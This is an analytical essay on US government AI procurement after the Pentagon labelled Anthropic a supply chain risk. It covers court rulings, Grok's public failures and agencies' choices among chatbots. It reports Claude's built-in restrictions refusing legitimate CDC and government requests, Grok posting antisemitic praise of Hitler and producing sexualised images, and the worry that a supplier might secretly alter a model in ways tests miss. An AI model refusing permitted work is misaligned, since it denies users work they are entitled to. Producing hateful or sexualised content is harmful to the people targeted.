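On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" and that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use an emergency law to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, these threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security.

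Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

The Pentagon's main argument was about control. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a four-page memo that the company's terms amounted to an "operational veto" and that it might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that it might tamper with a future version. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a broader case for the government on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, arguing that a supplier that reserves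 control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty that commanders can't accept.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to cover. Anthropic also said that it couldn't see, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

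### Limits on use and evidence of safety

The dispute was mostly about what Anthropic would allow, not how well anyone had tested Claude. News coverage that calls Anthropic the "safety" company can obscure this difference.

| | Limit on use | Evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A contract term against mass surveillance of Americans | Tests of how a new Claude model answers realistic military requests |
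| Who provides it | The supplier | The supplier, the buyer or an outside tester |
| What the buyer learns | What the supplier will not permit | How the model is likely to behave |
| Likely effect on a purchase | Makes the product less useful to a buyer who wants the forbidden use | Raises or lowers the buyer's confidence |

The Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic isn't evidence that proof of safety puts buyers off, because a model's terms of use can be strict or loose regardless of how safe it is or how thoroughly it has been tested. In its April 2026 order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the appeals court also said that Anthropic's refusal prompted the designation.

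Amodei said the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail. If that is right, the proposed contract limit on autonomous weapons partly reflected poor test results for that use. Pentagon officials wanted to judge for themselves whether Claude could do the job safely, and the court's account gives no sign that they responded with tests showing it could.

Restrictions can also be built into the model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. Declining questions about dangerous diseases may make a model safer for the public, but it makes the model less useful to an agency that studies those diseases. Certifying the model as cautious might therefore make the agency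 less willing to buy it.

### What the courts decided

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled largely for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public, and that an open disagreement over contract terms was not sabotage of the kind the law covered. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge added that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose these penalties.

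Four weeks later, however, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, which Hegseth had made under a different law from 2018. The court observed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block work the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

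The courts disagree partly about how much a test can prove. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before operational use. Judge Lin noted that the government's record contained no discussion of why those tests would miss a hidden change. At the Washington hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Tests that reliably catch a model its maker has secretly altered would address the Pentagon's stated fear. Without such tests, a pass offers little protection against tampering by any supplier, including the ones replacing Anthropic, and the Pentagon could only choose the company it trusted most.

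In late 2026 the second designation still stood. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. Judge Lin's ruling went against the wider ban, so civilian agencies can still buy from Anthropic.

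### Buying Grok after its public failures

xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which is now part of SpaceX, makes a chatbot called Grok. On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on Musk's social network, X. xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update that had been live for 16 hours, which it said affected the software around the model and not the model itself. Six days after the posts, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials must have chosen the companies well before the posts, but the posts didn't lead them to hold back xAI's award.

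GSA does seem to have reacted. Wired reported from internal emails and interviews that GSA dropped Grok from its planned government-wide deals after the posts. In late August, a senior official told staff to restore xAI as soon as possible, on the White House's instructions. GSA announced its deal with xAI on 25 September, five to seven weeks after its deals for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

If the posts caused that gap, the signal effect of a notorious safety failure was a delay of less than two months. The effect may have been even smaller, because Musk's public quarrel with Trump in June could also have held up a deal.

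A second failure had no visible effect on the government's adoption of Grok. In January 2026, Hegseth announced that Grok would join GenAI.mil, days after users had used it to make sexualised images of women and children. He wanted models without what he saw as ideological restrictions, and said the Pentagon would not use AI "that won't allow you to fight wars". xAI tightened restrictions on its image tools that month. In February it agreed to let the Pentagon use Grok on classified systems for all lawful purposes, the term that Anthropic was refusing. xAI's deal with GSA runs until March 2027.

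These episodes are limited evidence about Grok's safety in government, because they happened in a consumer product tied to a social network, and an office version may lack the features that went wrong. A cautious buyer would have wanted a test of the version it was buying, with published results that other agencies could use. FedRAMP's priority route for chatbots didn't include such a test.

### Capability, price and politics

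Agencies often seem to have given more weight to a model's capability than to the official view of its supplier. On 4 March 2026, the day after the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft, writing that "we are very close here." In April the National Security Agency and NASA began to deploy Mythos, a new Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills, according to news reports cited in Judge Lin's order. For a security agency, a test showing that a model can find and exploit software flaws is evidence of both danger and usefulness. Such a result can speed adoption, as long as the agency thinks it can control the model.

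Price can't explain much of the choice between suppliers, because the differences were too small to matter to a federal department. GSA's deal gave agencies Grok for $0.42 for 18 months, and the other chatbots were almost as cheap. But the near-free offers may have weakened the case for careful testing. An agency may feel it has little to lose by trying a product that costs almost nothing, even though the larger costs come later, when staff depend on it.

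The Pentagon's experience with Claude shows how long it can take to replace a model. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the department had not quite finished moving its classified work to other models, more than six months after Hegseth's order. Civilian agencies that used Claude mainly as a chatbot could stop much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it within about a week. Officials could presumably act on a bad test result just as quickly when the product is a general assistant, but only slowly once they have built it into their systems.

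Trump's order also gives researchers an unusual chance to measure the effect of politics separately from that of test results. Claude's test results were no worse on 27 February, when he issued the order, than the day before, so any sudden fall in civilian agencies' use of Claude was a response to the order. A court suspended the order on 26 March. Researchers could use logs from GSA's shared AI platform, which had offered Claude until the order, to see how many agencies came back and how soon. If agencies that had been satisfied with Claude stayed away after the suspension, fear of displeasing the White House would be a likely reason. Researchers could also compare the fall in use after the order with the change in use after a government laboratory publishes a bad result for a chatbot that agencies already have.
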